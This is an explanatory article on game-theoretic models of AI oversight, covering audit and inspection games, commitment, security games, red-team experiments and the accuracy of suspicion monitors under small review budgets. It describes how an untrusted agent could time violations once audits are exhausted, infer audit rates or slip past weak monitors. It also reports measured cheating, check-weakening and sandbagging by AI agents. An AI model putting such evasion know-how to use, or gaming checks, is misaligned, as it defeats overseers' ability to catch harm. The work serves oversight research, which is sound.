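# Calibrating game-theoretic models of AI oversight with red-team and blue-team experiments

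## AI oversight as a contest between two sides

AI oversight means watching an AI system and stopping or undoing its harmful actions. Some researchers model it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, one side decides what to check and the other decides how to behave. A few numbers determine the outcome: how many actions people can review, how often a reviewer recognises a harmful one, and what each side stands to gain or lose. Calibration means setting those numbers from data. Some of the data can come from experiments in which a red team plays a misbehaving AI system and a blue team tries to catch it.

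### Ten thousand changes and fifty reviews

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code with little supervision. The agent submits 10,000 changes a month. Nearly all of them are useful, and the agent programs better than most of the people it works with. But the company has no proof that the agent behaves as well when it isn't being watched as when it is. Some of the changes could be violations, meaning harmful or forbidden actions, such as switching off a security check or opening customer records to outsiders. An engineer who reads such a change carefully will usually see the problem, but careful reading takes time, and the company only has enough engineers to review 50 changes a month.

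In this example, the company is the overseer and the agent is the untrusted model. The agent is called untrusted because the company lacks sufficient evidence that it is safe, although it may be well behaved. A trusted monitor, which is a weaker AI system, reads all 10,000 changes and scores each one for suspicion. The company uses a weaker system because it has better reason to believe that such a system will not misbehave, whereas a second copy of the agent might share any fault the agent has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists this pairing of people with "relatively trusted weaker systems" among the open research problems. It also reports that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own firms, and that nobody has verified that the overseeing systems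 behave as intended. The monitor's trustworthiness is therefore an assumption, and the rest of the analysis depends on it.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) explains why a limit like fifty reviews in 10,000 is hard to avoid. Storing a record of every step an agent takes becomes impractical when, for example, a bank uses agents to work on thousands of new clients. Automatic checks use computing power, and a filter that Anthropic built to detect rule-breaking outputs at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and reserving the heavier analysis for the small share that the light check flags. Human reviewers also wear out. In security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, 71% of staff suffer from burnout. The company with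 the coding agent has much the same arrangement as Anthropic, with a light check on everything and a close review of very little.

Careful review catches few violations on its own. The audit budget, the share of actions that can get a careful review, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read, a share called the audit accuracy. If the company picks its 50 changes at random, it has a 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.4%, chance of catching any given violation. An agent that slips in ten violations a month (a violation rate of 0.1%) then has about a 96% chance of going undetected all month, and the company can expect to catch one violation roughly every two years.

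Suppose the engineers instead read the 50 changes to which the monitor gives the highest suspicion scores. If half of the violations are among those 50, the detection probability rises to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the company catches about four of the ten violations each month. This hundredfold gain comes entirely from the ranking, since the reviewers' skill and the budget are unchanged. Detection therefore depends heavily on how well the monitor ranks changes when the agent is doing its best to look harmless.

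### Players, strategies and payoffs

AI oversight differs from ordinary quality control because a capable agent might change its behavior in response to the inspection plan. A factory can estimate its defect rate by testing one bolt in every 200, since bolts do not respond to inspection. If an agent's conduct depends on the odds of a review, the violation rate depends on the company's review policy, while the best policy for the company depends on the violation rate. Nobody can work out one without the other. Game theorists call any situation with this structure a game and describe it by its players, strategies and payoffs.

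The players are the parties that make choices, here the company and the agent. The monitor is not a player because it is assumed to be trustworthy. Like a smoke alarm, it has error rates but no policy of its own. If the monitor could misbehave too, the game would need a third player.

A strategy is a complete plan for the choices a player will face. The company could review the 50 most suspicious changes, 50 at random, or the 30 most suspicious and 20 at random. The agent could commit a violation at every opportunity, at some low rate, or never. A strategy can include random choices, and the overseer's often should, because predictable reviews are easy to avoid.

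Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. For a single change there are four outcomes:

| | The change is harmless | The change is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **The company reviews it** | An engineer loses some time | The reviewer probably catches it, and the company may withdraw the agent |
| **The company lets it through** | The company gets useful work at no extra cost | The harm happens |

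The company can put rough prices on its side of this table, but the agent's payoffs are much harder to estimate. They need not represent feelings or wishes. Saying that the agent "gains" 5 from an undetected violation and "loses" 20 from a detected one is a way to predict how likely detection must be for it to refrain from violations. The prediction can be wrong, and a newly trained model may have no record of past choices from which to estimate the payoffs.

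In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) model oversight as a security game, a framework that planners have used to schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard. A defender with limited resources commits to a plan for covering a set of targets. An attacker observes the plan and strikes one target. Each player has two payoffs for each target, one if the defender covers it and one if not. The defender does at least as well when the target is covered, and the attacker does at least as well when it is uncovered. For the software company, the targets might be kinds of change (payment code, login code, documentation), and the resources are the 50 reviews.

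Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the whole plan. This is a strong assumption, but they defend it as cautious, because a policy that holds up when some of it leaks will probably hold up when less does. The attacker can be an AI system with aims, a corrupt contributor, or a stand-in for the overseer's ignorance of where failures will come from. People who doubt that present models scheme can therefore use the framework, but the payoffs mean something different when the attacker stands for ignorance, because there are then no preferences to measure. Kim and colleagues list two key practical challenges: estimating payoffs in real pipelines and learning about attackers from a limited stock of red-team records.

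The two sides in an oversight game can share a goal. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask for help, and a human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the agent only if it has asked, whereas the software company can review any change. In the simplest version, both players share one reward. Overman and Bayati chose its values themselves: a penalty of 50 for a safety violation and 0.1 for each request and each act of oversight. They then trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on a similar game built from office and household tasks. The trained agent asked for help at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

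These are good results for a design, but they are weak evidence about agents that somebody else has trained, because the players had learned from the payoffs that the researchers wrote down. The software company doesn't know what payoffs its coding agent acts on.

### Red, blue and rule-setting teams

In 2023, researchers began running experiments that pit an overseer against an untrusted model, and they soon described these experiments as formal games. The roles come from computer security. In its glossary entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team of mock attackers that shows what successful attacks would do to an organisation, and a blue team that defends the organisation's systems. In an AI oversight experiment, the blue team plays the company. It chooses the monitor, sets the threshold for suspicion and decides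 how to allocate the reviews. The red team, which may be people, models or both, plays an agent that is trying to cause harm.

A third group, which the same NIST glossary calls the *White Team*, acts as referee. It helps to set the rules of engagement and the metrics, scores both sides, settles disputes and draws lessons afterwards. In a small AI experiment, the researchers running the study may do all of this themselves, and the role is easy to overlook.

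The rule-setters fix much of the game in advance. They choose the tasks, define what counts as a violation and decide how much the red team may know about the monitor. When they allow the blue team 50 reviews, they set the audit budget at 0.5%, and the results do not show whether a busy company would carry out 50 reviews in the month before a product launch. They also set the red team's payoffs through the scoring rule. If a red team earns a point for each undetected violation and loses three for each detected one, a competent red team will play to those payoffs, but the experiment does not show whether an AI agent in use at a company acts on anything like a three-to-one ratio.

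NIST also says the blue team should defend over a significant period of time and in a representative operational context. An experiment with a few hundred short programming tasks only partly meets this standard, so its numbers may not carry over to a year of real work.

The contest produces an attack success rate, which is the share of red-team attempts that cause the harm and escape detection. If the red team in a trial for the software company makes 200 attempts and 90 of them succeed, the attack success rate is 45%.

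### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The 45% figure is an estimate of how often the agent would succeed if it tried to cause harm. The red team's results don't measure how likely the agent is to try, because the red team was instructed to try every time. It would therefore be a mistake to tell the company's board that the agent has a 45% chance of causing harm.

Researchers distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a capability as roughly something that a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to build a weapon but decline to explain it. The relevant propensity for oversight is how often a model commits violations without being told to.

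The two quantities multiply. Count every attempt as a violation, and the expected number of successful ones in a month is

10,000 × violation rate × attack success rate.

With an attack success rate of 45% and a violation rate of 0.1%, the company suffers 4.5 successful violations a month. At a violation rate of 0.001%, it suffers one about every 22 months, and at zero it suffers none. All three agents are compatible with the same red-team result because they would be equally dangerous if they tried.

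There is still a reasonable case for studying ability first. An agent that cannot do the harm is safe whatever its tendencies, so an overseer with evidence of inability does not have to settle the hard question of its motives. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats demonstrated lack of capability as evidence of safety, provided that the model is not deliberately underperforming in the tests and that the argument allows for tools or further training that could strengthen the model later. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so one red team's failure does not show that another would fail.

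The argument against measuring only ability is that it groups together very different situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into AI scheming, concedes that a capable model poses a risk even without any tendency to misbehave, but holds that the risk is of a different order because a fully compliant model can be told what to do. There is some experimental evidence that models of similar ability can differ in their tendency to misbehave. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out each turn almost equally well, at about 85%, but differed widely in their propensity to do excessive harm. Questioning them afterwards did not help distinguish them, because both mostly refused under the stronger framing of the questions. This is only one pair of models in one simulation, but it is enough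 to show that models cannot be ranked by danger on ability alone.

Researchers have started to measure propensity directly. *PropensityBench* gives models simulated access to dangerous capabilities to see what they would do with them. Its premise is that most safety tests look only at what a model can do. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses 11 environments that offer a model the chance to do something people would disapprove of. It varies 12 features of the surroundings independently and estimates the effect of each one statistically. This design responds to critics who called earlier work of this sort anecdotal and said it lacked proper controls. The researchers trust their findings about individual models more than their comparisons between models.

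The company would still face two difficulties. The first is that violations are rare. At a violation rate of 0.001%, its agent commits one violation in ten months, which the reviewers may well miss. The second is that some models can recognise a test, and if a model behaves well because it is being tested, its good behaviour is poor evidence of a low violation rate. Casper and Mindermann cite an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The model's output included so many remarks that it was probably in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not offer reliable evidence about the model's real alignment.

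A game-theoretic model can provide the violation rate when no measurement is available. The modeller assumes payoffs for the agent, then calculates the rate from the agent's best response, which is the choice with the highest expected payoff against the company's policy. The main attraction of this approach is that the same calculation also gives rates for policies the company has never tried, such as 100 reviews a month or a better monitor. All of these rates depend on the assumed payoffs.

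Suppose the company builds the model. It knows its audit budget, has measured the error rates of its reviewers and monitor, and has an attack success rate from a red team, but it has had to guess the agent's gains and losses. The model predicts how many violations will get through under a new policy, and the result of a second contest is close to the prediction. The measured error rates alone might explain that agreement, regardless of the guessed payoffs. If the prediction had been wrong, a different guess about the payoffs might have made the model fit. It is therefore unclear what researchers have tested when they measure some of a game's parameters and assume the others.

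## The audit game and how it is solved

The smallest useful model of the software company and its agent covers a single change. The agent either does harmless work or commits a violation, and the company either audits the change or lets it through. Five numbers determine the payoffs. The agent gains *g* if the company misses a violation and loses *p*, the penalty, if the company catches it. An audit costs the company *c*. If the change is a violation, the audit detects it with probability *r*, the audit accuracy, and detection prevents a loss of *L*.

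Game theorists call this an inspection game, which requires a rule that one party may gain by breaking. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish it from search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, where hiding is legitimate.

As an example, let g = 1, p = 4, r = 0.8, c = 1 and L = 100. The agent's two payoffs and the company's two are on separate scales, and only the ratio within each pair matters, so the agent's gain doesn't need a dollar value.

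| | The agent does harmless work | The agent commits a violation |
|---|---|---|
| **The company audits** | Company −1, agent 0 | Company −21, agent −3 |
| **The company does not audit** | Company 0, agent 0 | Company −100, agent 1 |

The audit misses one violation in five, so when the company audits a violation, its expected loss is 1 for the audit plus 0.2 × 100 for the harm, or 21. The agent's expected payoff is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4, or −3.

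### Solving for the two rates

If the agent never commits violations, the company saves money by never auditing. But if the company never audits, the agent gains by violating every time. The company should then audit everything, and the agent should then stop violating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. No pair of fixed choices meets this condition here, because one player would always gain by switching. The game's only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both players choose at random with set probabilities.

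A player randomises only if its two options are worth the same to it, since otherwise it would always take the better one. Each player's probability must therefore make the *other* player indifferent.

If the company audits a share q of changes at random, it catches any given violation with probability qr. The agent's expected payoff from a violation is

(1 − qr)g − qrp,

and harmless work gives it 0. Setting the two equal gives the audit share:

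q = g / (r(g + p)).

For the company, suppose a share v of the changes are violations. An audit costs c and prevents an expected loss of vrL. The two are equal when

v = c / (rL).

With the example numbers, q = 1/(0.8 × 5) = 0.25 and v = 1/(0.8 × 100) = 0.0125. In a month of 10,000 changes, the company audits 2,500, the agent commits 125 violations, and the company catches 25 of them. The company's average cost is 1.25 per change, of which 0.25 is auditing and 1.00 is harm from undetected violations.

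The formulas apply only when both answers lie between 0 and 1. If an audit costs more than it can save (c greater than rL), the company never audits and the agent always violates. If the penalty is too small, even auditing everything doesn't deter the agent, because it still gains on average from a violation. In the example, the penalty must exceed 0.25.

### Why a higher penalty leaves violations where they were

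The formula for the violation rate contains neither g nor p, so the agent's payoffs affect only how much the company audits. The company's costs affect only how often the agent violates. Audit accuracy affects both the audit rate and the violation rate.

| Change to the example | Audit share (q) | Violation rate (v) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| The penalty rises from 4 to 9 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
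| The agent's gain rises from 1 to 2 | 0.417 | 0.0125 |
| The cost of an audit rises from 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| The loss from a violation rises from 100 to 200 | 0.25 | 0.00625 |
| Audit accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 halves the auditing but leaves the violation rate unchanged. If the company kept auditing a quarter of the changes, the agent would stop violating, the audits would find nothing, and the company would cut them back until violating was worthwhile again. Harm rises slightly, because the agent still commits 125 violations a month but the company now catches about 12 of them instead of 25. By its own accounting the company is no worse off, because it saves on audits exactly what it loses in extra harm.

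The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker had treated crime as a calculation in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. On that view, a harsher penalty deters crime if the chance of punishment stays fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected that it doesn't stay fixed. Choosing whether to carry an umbrella is a decision problem because the choice doesn't affect the weather, whereas choosing whether to speed past a possible police patrol is a game because the police respond to how people drive. He called confusing the two the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, and Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, set out the consequence for criminal justice.

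Researchers have disagreed about this claim. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, found that it holds in some games and fails in others. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, derived the original claim again from two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more strategies. Laboratory experiments, including those in Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, have since tested the claim on people.

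The violation rate is independent of the penalty only if the penalty affects the agent alone, and with AI agents it very likely affects the overseer too. Suppose the penalty is withdrawal of the agent, and the company loses 50 in useful work each time it withdraws one. Catching a violation is then worth 100 − 50 to the company, and the violation rate doubles from 0.0125 to 1/(0.8 × 50), or 0.025. If withdrawal instead prevents another 100 of future harm, the violation rate is half the original, or 0.00625.

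The predicted violation rate depends only on c, r and L, which the company can measure. The company has to guess the agent's payoffs, but these affect only the prediction of its own audit share, which it already knows.

### When the company moves first

So far neither side has known the other's choice in advance. A company could instead announce its audit policy and stick to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist who studied competition between firms when one moves first. The leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, and the follower observes it and chooses its best response.

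A small game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the value of commitment. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so if they choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down first, the follower's best reply is Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do even better by committing to a fair coin toss between Up and Down. The follower then expects 0.5 from either Left or Right, and the leader averages 2.5 if the follower chooses Right. To break the tie, the leader can weight the coin very slightly towards Down, which makes Right strictly better for the follower.

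The same thing happens in the audit game. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that an inspector who can commit should audit at the mixed-equilibrium rate, and that the inspectee then complies. The company still audits 25% of changes, or 26% to break the tie, but the violation rate falls from 0.0125 to zero and the company's cost per change falls from 1.25 to about 0.25. The agent gets zero with or without commitment.

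Commitment also makes the penalty useful again. At p = 9, a committed company needs to audit only 12.5% of changes to deter all violations. Tsebelis's conclusion therefore depends on the overseer being unable to commit. Some predictions remain counterintuitive even with commitment. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, analyses a variant with the inspector as leader in which stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more infractions.

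A commitment to audit is hard to keep. After a month without violations, every audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, and the engineers have other work to do. If they quietly stop, the game goes back to the version with 125 violations a month. Von Stengel's inspector commits itself with a "roulette wheel", a device that calls inspections with a probability that others can verify. A software company could get a similar effect from a release system that picks changes at random and holds them until a reviewer signs.

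The agent also has to know the policy. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated games in which the follower must infer the leader's random strategy from past moves, and it proves that the leader can limit the resulting loss if the game is almost purely cooperative or almost purely competitive. The audit game is neither, since both sides lose when the company catches a violation. Suppose an agent estimates the audit rate from the share of its last 20 changes that were audited. If the company audits 25% of changes at random, there is a 41% chance that it audited fewer than five of those 20, in which case the agent violates. Auditing 40% would cut that chance to 5%. The extra audits can therefore be worthwhile when the agent has to estimate the rate, even though they would waste money if the agent knew it.

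Either share is far more than a company can review if it has 50 reviews for 10,000 changes. If it picks those changes at random, the detection probability is 0.4%, and the agent would refrain only if the penalty were at least 249 times the gain. But however the company picks them, the agent refrains once the detection probability d exceeds g/(g + p), which is 0.2 in the example. The monitor's ranking raised d to 0.4, so the 50 reviews are enough as long as the ranking keeps d above 0.2 when the agent is choosing which violations to commit.

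A fixed stock of audits creates another problem if the agent can count them. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer stretch of time, and the inspectee sees each one. Suppose there are three weeks, one inspection that never misses, and a penalty of four times the gain from a violation. Under his formula, the inspector inspects in the first week with probability 1/7, in the second with probability 1/6 if the inspection is still unused, and in the third with certainty if it is still unused. The inspection therefore happens in the last week with probability 5/7. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspectee complies while the inspection is in reserve and violates once it is gone. The schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow it without knowing that number. The software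 company therefore has reason to keep the agent from finding out when the month's reviews have run out.

### When the adversary always attacks

All of this assumes that the agent can be deterred. A more cautious overseer can assume that the adversary always attacks and tries to do as much harm as possible. The game is then zero-sum, because only harm counts and one side's loss is the other's gain. The company still has to decide where to audit, but no longer has to decide whether to audit.

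Suppose it has one audit slot and two targets. A successful attack on the payment code does harm of 10, and one on the login code does harm of 4. The audit never misses. If the company audits the payment code with probability x, an attack there costs it 10(1 − x) on average, and an attack on the login code costs it 4x. The adversary picks whichever is larger, so the company does best by making them equal:

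10(1 − x) = 4x, which gives x = 10/14, or 0.714.

The company's expected loss is 2.86. If it always guarded the payment code, it would lose 4, because the adversary would attack the login code. If it chose which to guard by tossing a coin, it would expect to lose 5. When the harm from the login code is 8 instead of 4, the company audits the payment code with probability 0.556 and expects to lose 4.44. When that harm is 4, the adversary's equilibrium strategy is to attack the login code 71% of the time, since the login code is less valuable but also less well guarded.

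The company loses nothing by announcing this policy, since it has already allowed for the worst reply. It also doesn't have to guess g or p to solve the game. In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the game theorist Akira Okada notes that optimal strategies in zero-sum inspection games depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. He writes that to ask whether inspections deter, a modeller must add "political parameters, in the form of utility functions". An overseer of AI can measure much of the technical part with a red team, but the political parameters are uncertain.

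Because the model cautiously assumes that violations always happen, it cannot predict how often they do. A company that plans for the worst case may therefore spend a lot guarding against an agent that would never have attacked, and it could not learn this from the calculation.

### What a wrong number costs

Suppose the company measured an accuracy of 0.8 on practice violations, but its reviewers recognise only half of the agent's actual violations. With r = 0.5, deterrence needs an audit share of 1/(0.5 × 5), or 0.4. The company has committed to 0.25, so its detection probability is 0.125, short of the 0.2 it needs. The agent's expected payoff from each violation is now 1 − 0.125 × 5, or 0.375, so its best response is to violate every time. The company's expected loss per change is 87.75 instead of the 0.25 it planned for.

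Underestimating accuracy does much less harm than overestimating it, so it makes sense to round the accuracy down. A company that assumes an accuracy of 0.5 when the true value is 0.8 audits 40% of changes when 25% would be enough, and wastes 0.15 per change. An error in the payoffs can do as much damage as an error in accuracy. If the true penalty were 2 instead of 4, the required share would rise to 41.7%.

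The jump from no violations to constant violations comes from the assumption that the agent always takes the better option, however small the difference. If the agent responded more gradually, the violation rate would change gradually too.

Errors in the worst-case version do less damage. If the company thinks the login code is worth 4 when it is worth 8, it audits the payment code with probability 0.714, and the adversary attacks the login code, causing an expected loss of 5.71. That is twice the loss the company predicted, but only 29% more than the 4.44 it would have expected to lose using the correct value.

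### From arms control to AI agents

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the theory to arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, from which it spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Von Stengel's model derives from a game by the mathematician Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods to catch a single violation. In 1966 Michael Maschler let the inspector announce its random policy and gave the two sides non-zero-sum payoffs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, became a major user of such models. Its stated aim is to deter "by the risk of early detection". Much of the later work is therefore about how long a violation goes unnoticed, which the single-change game leaves out.

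Since 2007, researchers on security games have studied where to inspect rather than whether to inspect. Kim and colleagues report that US agencies, including the Federal Air Marshal Service, have saved over $100 million by using these games. Large security games remain solvable partly because researchers assume that each payoff depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender has covered it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not suit AI agents, whose tasks often involve many connected steps with no obvious boundary around a target.

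They propose three uses in AI, each with a different scarce resource. A developer could decide which human ratings to recheck before training a model on them. It could divide expert reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, where errors differ in frequency and harm. Or it could decide which model to trust with which task. They emphasize the people and institutions around the AI system. They only propose these uses and report no experiment.

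*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds on Becker and applies the audit game to training. Its players are two language models, a solver that writes code and an auditor that decides whether to check it. The equilibrium has the same form as the one above. The auditor's checking rate equals the solver's extra gain from a bad answer divided by the gap between the solver's rewards for a good and a bad verdict. A harsher punishment widens this gap, so the auditor checks less often, but the solver's error rate stays the same.

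Agarwal and colleagues choose most of the payoffs themselves, as rewards in training, so they avoid the software company's problem of guessing what its agent gains, but they still have to assume the extra gain from misbehaving. They point out that the mixed equilibrium is not generally stable. Training changes a model a little at a time, and two models that keep adjusting to each other may not settle at the predicted rates. To address this, they keep changing the rewards during training. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this cut hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%.

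Overman and Bayati design a game that avoids the chase. Their Oversight Game is meant for agents that escape human control by accident, and it gives a fixed, already trained agent the choice between acting and asking. Their main guarantee is that the human does not lose when the agent gains by acting more independently. They prove this under two conditions. Asking must be a burden to the agent, and the game must have a potential, which is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player changes strategy.

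Games with a potential have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The audit game has no such equilibrium, so it cannot have a potential and the guarantee does not apply. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this sort of limit and treat their conditions as specifications for a designer to meet. We can infer little from those conditions about an agent that gains from violations and does not ask.

Agents may not learn good behaviour in training, even when audits make it their best option. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies teams of agents that share a reward for finished tasks. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it, but the team then loses the reward. An auditor with a limited budget checks agents at random and fines those that failed to report.

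Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1 to the team, and expected fines total 1.5 if all of them stay silent. The team earns −0.5 if all four stay silent and 0 if all four report, so it does better by reporting. Now suppose the four are copies that share one policy but act independently, and training has taught them to stay silent. If training lowers each agent's chance of silence from 100% to 99%, the task goes through with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. The team loses 0.039 in reward and saves only 0.015 in fines, so training pushes it back towards silence. The team learns to report only if each agent's chance of silence starts below about 72%. Removing this trap would require total expected fines above 4, the value of the task multiplied by the number of witnesses.

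Casheekar and Tangirala found a solution that needs fewer audits. They give the witnesses of each task separate policies and concentrate the audits on one group until its members gain more by reporting than by staying silent, whatever the others do. That group's reports stop some of the tasks, which leaves the remaining agents less to gain from silence, so the next group needs fewer audits. The researchers tested the method on simulated teams, most of them with 64 agents and 128 tasks, that had learned to stay silent before the audits began. With the same audits, 51% of unsafe tasks went through when witnesses had separate policies, against 85% when the researchers shuffled the groups. In a further set of teams, the share of unsafe tasks that went through was 42 percentage points lower with this method than with a plan that had the same audit budget but only made collective silence unprofitable.

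These are improvements on a poor baseline. Only 9 of the 48 main runs with separate policies ended with almost no unsafe tasks and most legitimate ones intact, although in theory idealised training would achieve this in every case. The method also depends on knowing who witnesses what. When the researchers planned the groups and audits from records that named the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, the share of unsafe tasks that went through rose from 51% to 66%.

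## Monitor accuracy when few actions can be audited

The software company's 50 monthly reviews deter the agent only while the detection probability stays above 20%. That probability depends largely on the monitor's two error rates. The miss rate is the share of violations the monitor does not flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. An overseer can lower one rate by accepting a higher value of the other, but a small audit budget leaves little choice.

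### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most monitors give each action a score. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming jobs, an AI judge rated 1,300 runs for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. A score near 0 meant honest engineering, about 0.3 meant a first step that looked like cheating, and 0.85 or more meant that the finished work deliberately bypassed the checks. An overseer picks a threshold and flags everything that scores at or above it. A threshold of 0.3 catches more cheating than one of 0.85, but it also flags agents that took one odd-looking step and then did the job properly.

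The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every threshold. Its horizontal axis is the false-alarm rate, and its vertical axis is the share of violations caught, which is 1 minus the miss rate. At the bottom left corner the threshold is so strict that the monitor flags nothing, and at the top right it flags everything. The curve for a monitor that scores at random follows the diagonal between those corners, while the curve for a good monitor rises steeply near the left edge.

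Suppose V of N actions are violations, the miss rate is m and the false-alarm rate is f. The expected number of flags is

F = V(1 − m) + (N − V)f.

An overseer who can read B actions should lower the threshold until F reaches B. With 10,000 changes and 50 reviews, false alarms alone use up the whole budget at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. If the company wants to read every flag, it can therefore use only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is 0.5% or less.

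Other overseers can review more actions, but still not many. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assembled *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 logs of AI agents at work, to measure how well monitors perform. It estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries of internal agent activity a week.

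In practice, the scores may be too coarse to set the threshold that the budget requires. METR asked its monitors for scores from 0 to 10, but they rarely used the values in between. If 110 of the company's changes get the top score, no threshold can select only 50 of them, so the company has to choose among the 110 some other way.

### Ten violations among 10,000 changes

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ten of the month's 10,000 changes are violations.

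| | Violations | Harmless changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| **Not flagged** | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |

Only about 9% of the changes the monitor flags are violations, even though it flags just 1% of harmless changes, because harmless changes outnumber violations 999 to 1.

The company can read 50 of the 109 flagged changes. If it picks them at random, it reads about 4.3 violations and, with an audit accuracy (r) of 80%, catches about 3.5. The detection probability is

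d = (1 − m) × (B/F) × r = 0.95 × (50/109.4) × 0.8,

or 35%. That is enough to deter the agent in the example, but less than half of the 76% that the company would get if it could read every flag. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 87% of violations caught, which METR's best monitors achieved on one kind of misbehaviour, there would be about 508 flags and d would fall to 7%. The company would do better to read the 50 highest scores, provided that the scores distinguish among the flagged changes.

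The share of flags that mark actual violations depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the violation rate. The table varies only the violation rate and uses the same monitor throughout.

| Violation rate | Flags per 10,000 actions | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1,134 | 92% |
| 1.9% | 279 | 65% |
| 0.25% | 124 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 109 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.1% |

The first three rates come from measurements. Tests that tempt a model to cheat produce high rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. Opus 5.5's rate was only 4.1% in separate tests by the startup Gray Swan, for which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a range from 0.8% to 62.8% across models.

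Ordinary work produces far fewer violations than cheating benchmarks do. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents severely weakened the checks on their work in 1.9% of sessions in a public collection and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, which ran the study. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that when OpenAI re-ran its employees' real coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of them. A monitor whose flags are nearly always right on a cheating benchmark may therefore raise mostly false alarms on ordinary work.

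### Why the average over the whole curve misleads

Researchers often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it (AUC or AUROC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless action, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. METR's best monitors reached AUCs of 0.96 for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and 0.91 for sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, also compares AI judges by AUC.

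The AUC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, and the company has the capacity to handle only rates up to 0.5%. Performance in that range contributes at most 0.005 to the AUC.

Suppose monitor A ranks 90% of violations among the most suspicious 10% of changes, but rarely at the very top. Monitor B gives 60% of violations the highest scores, but scores the other 40% no differently from harmless work.

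| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Share caught at a 10% false-alarm rate | 90% | 64% |
| Violations among the 50 highest scores | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Detection probability with 50 reviews | 8% | 48% |

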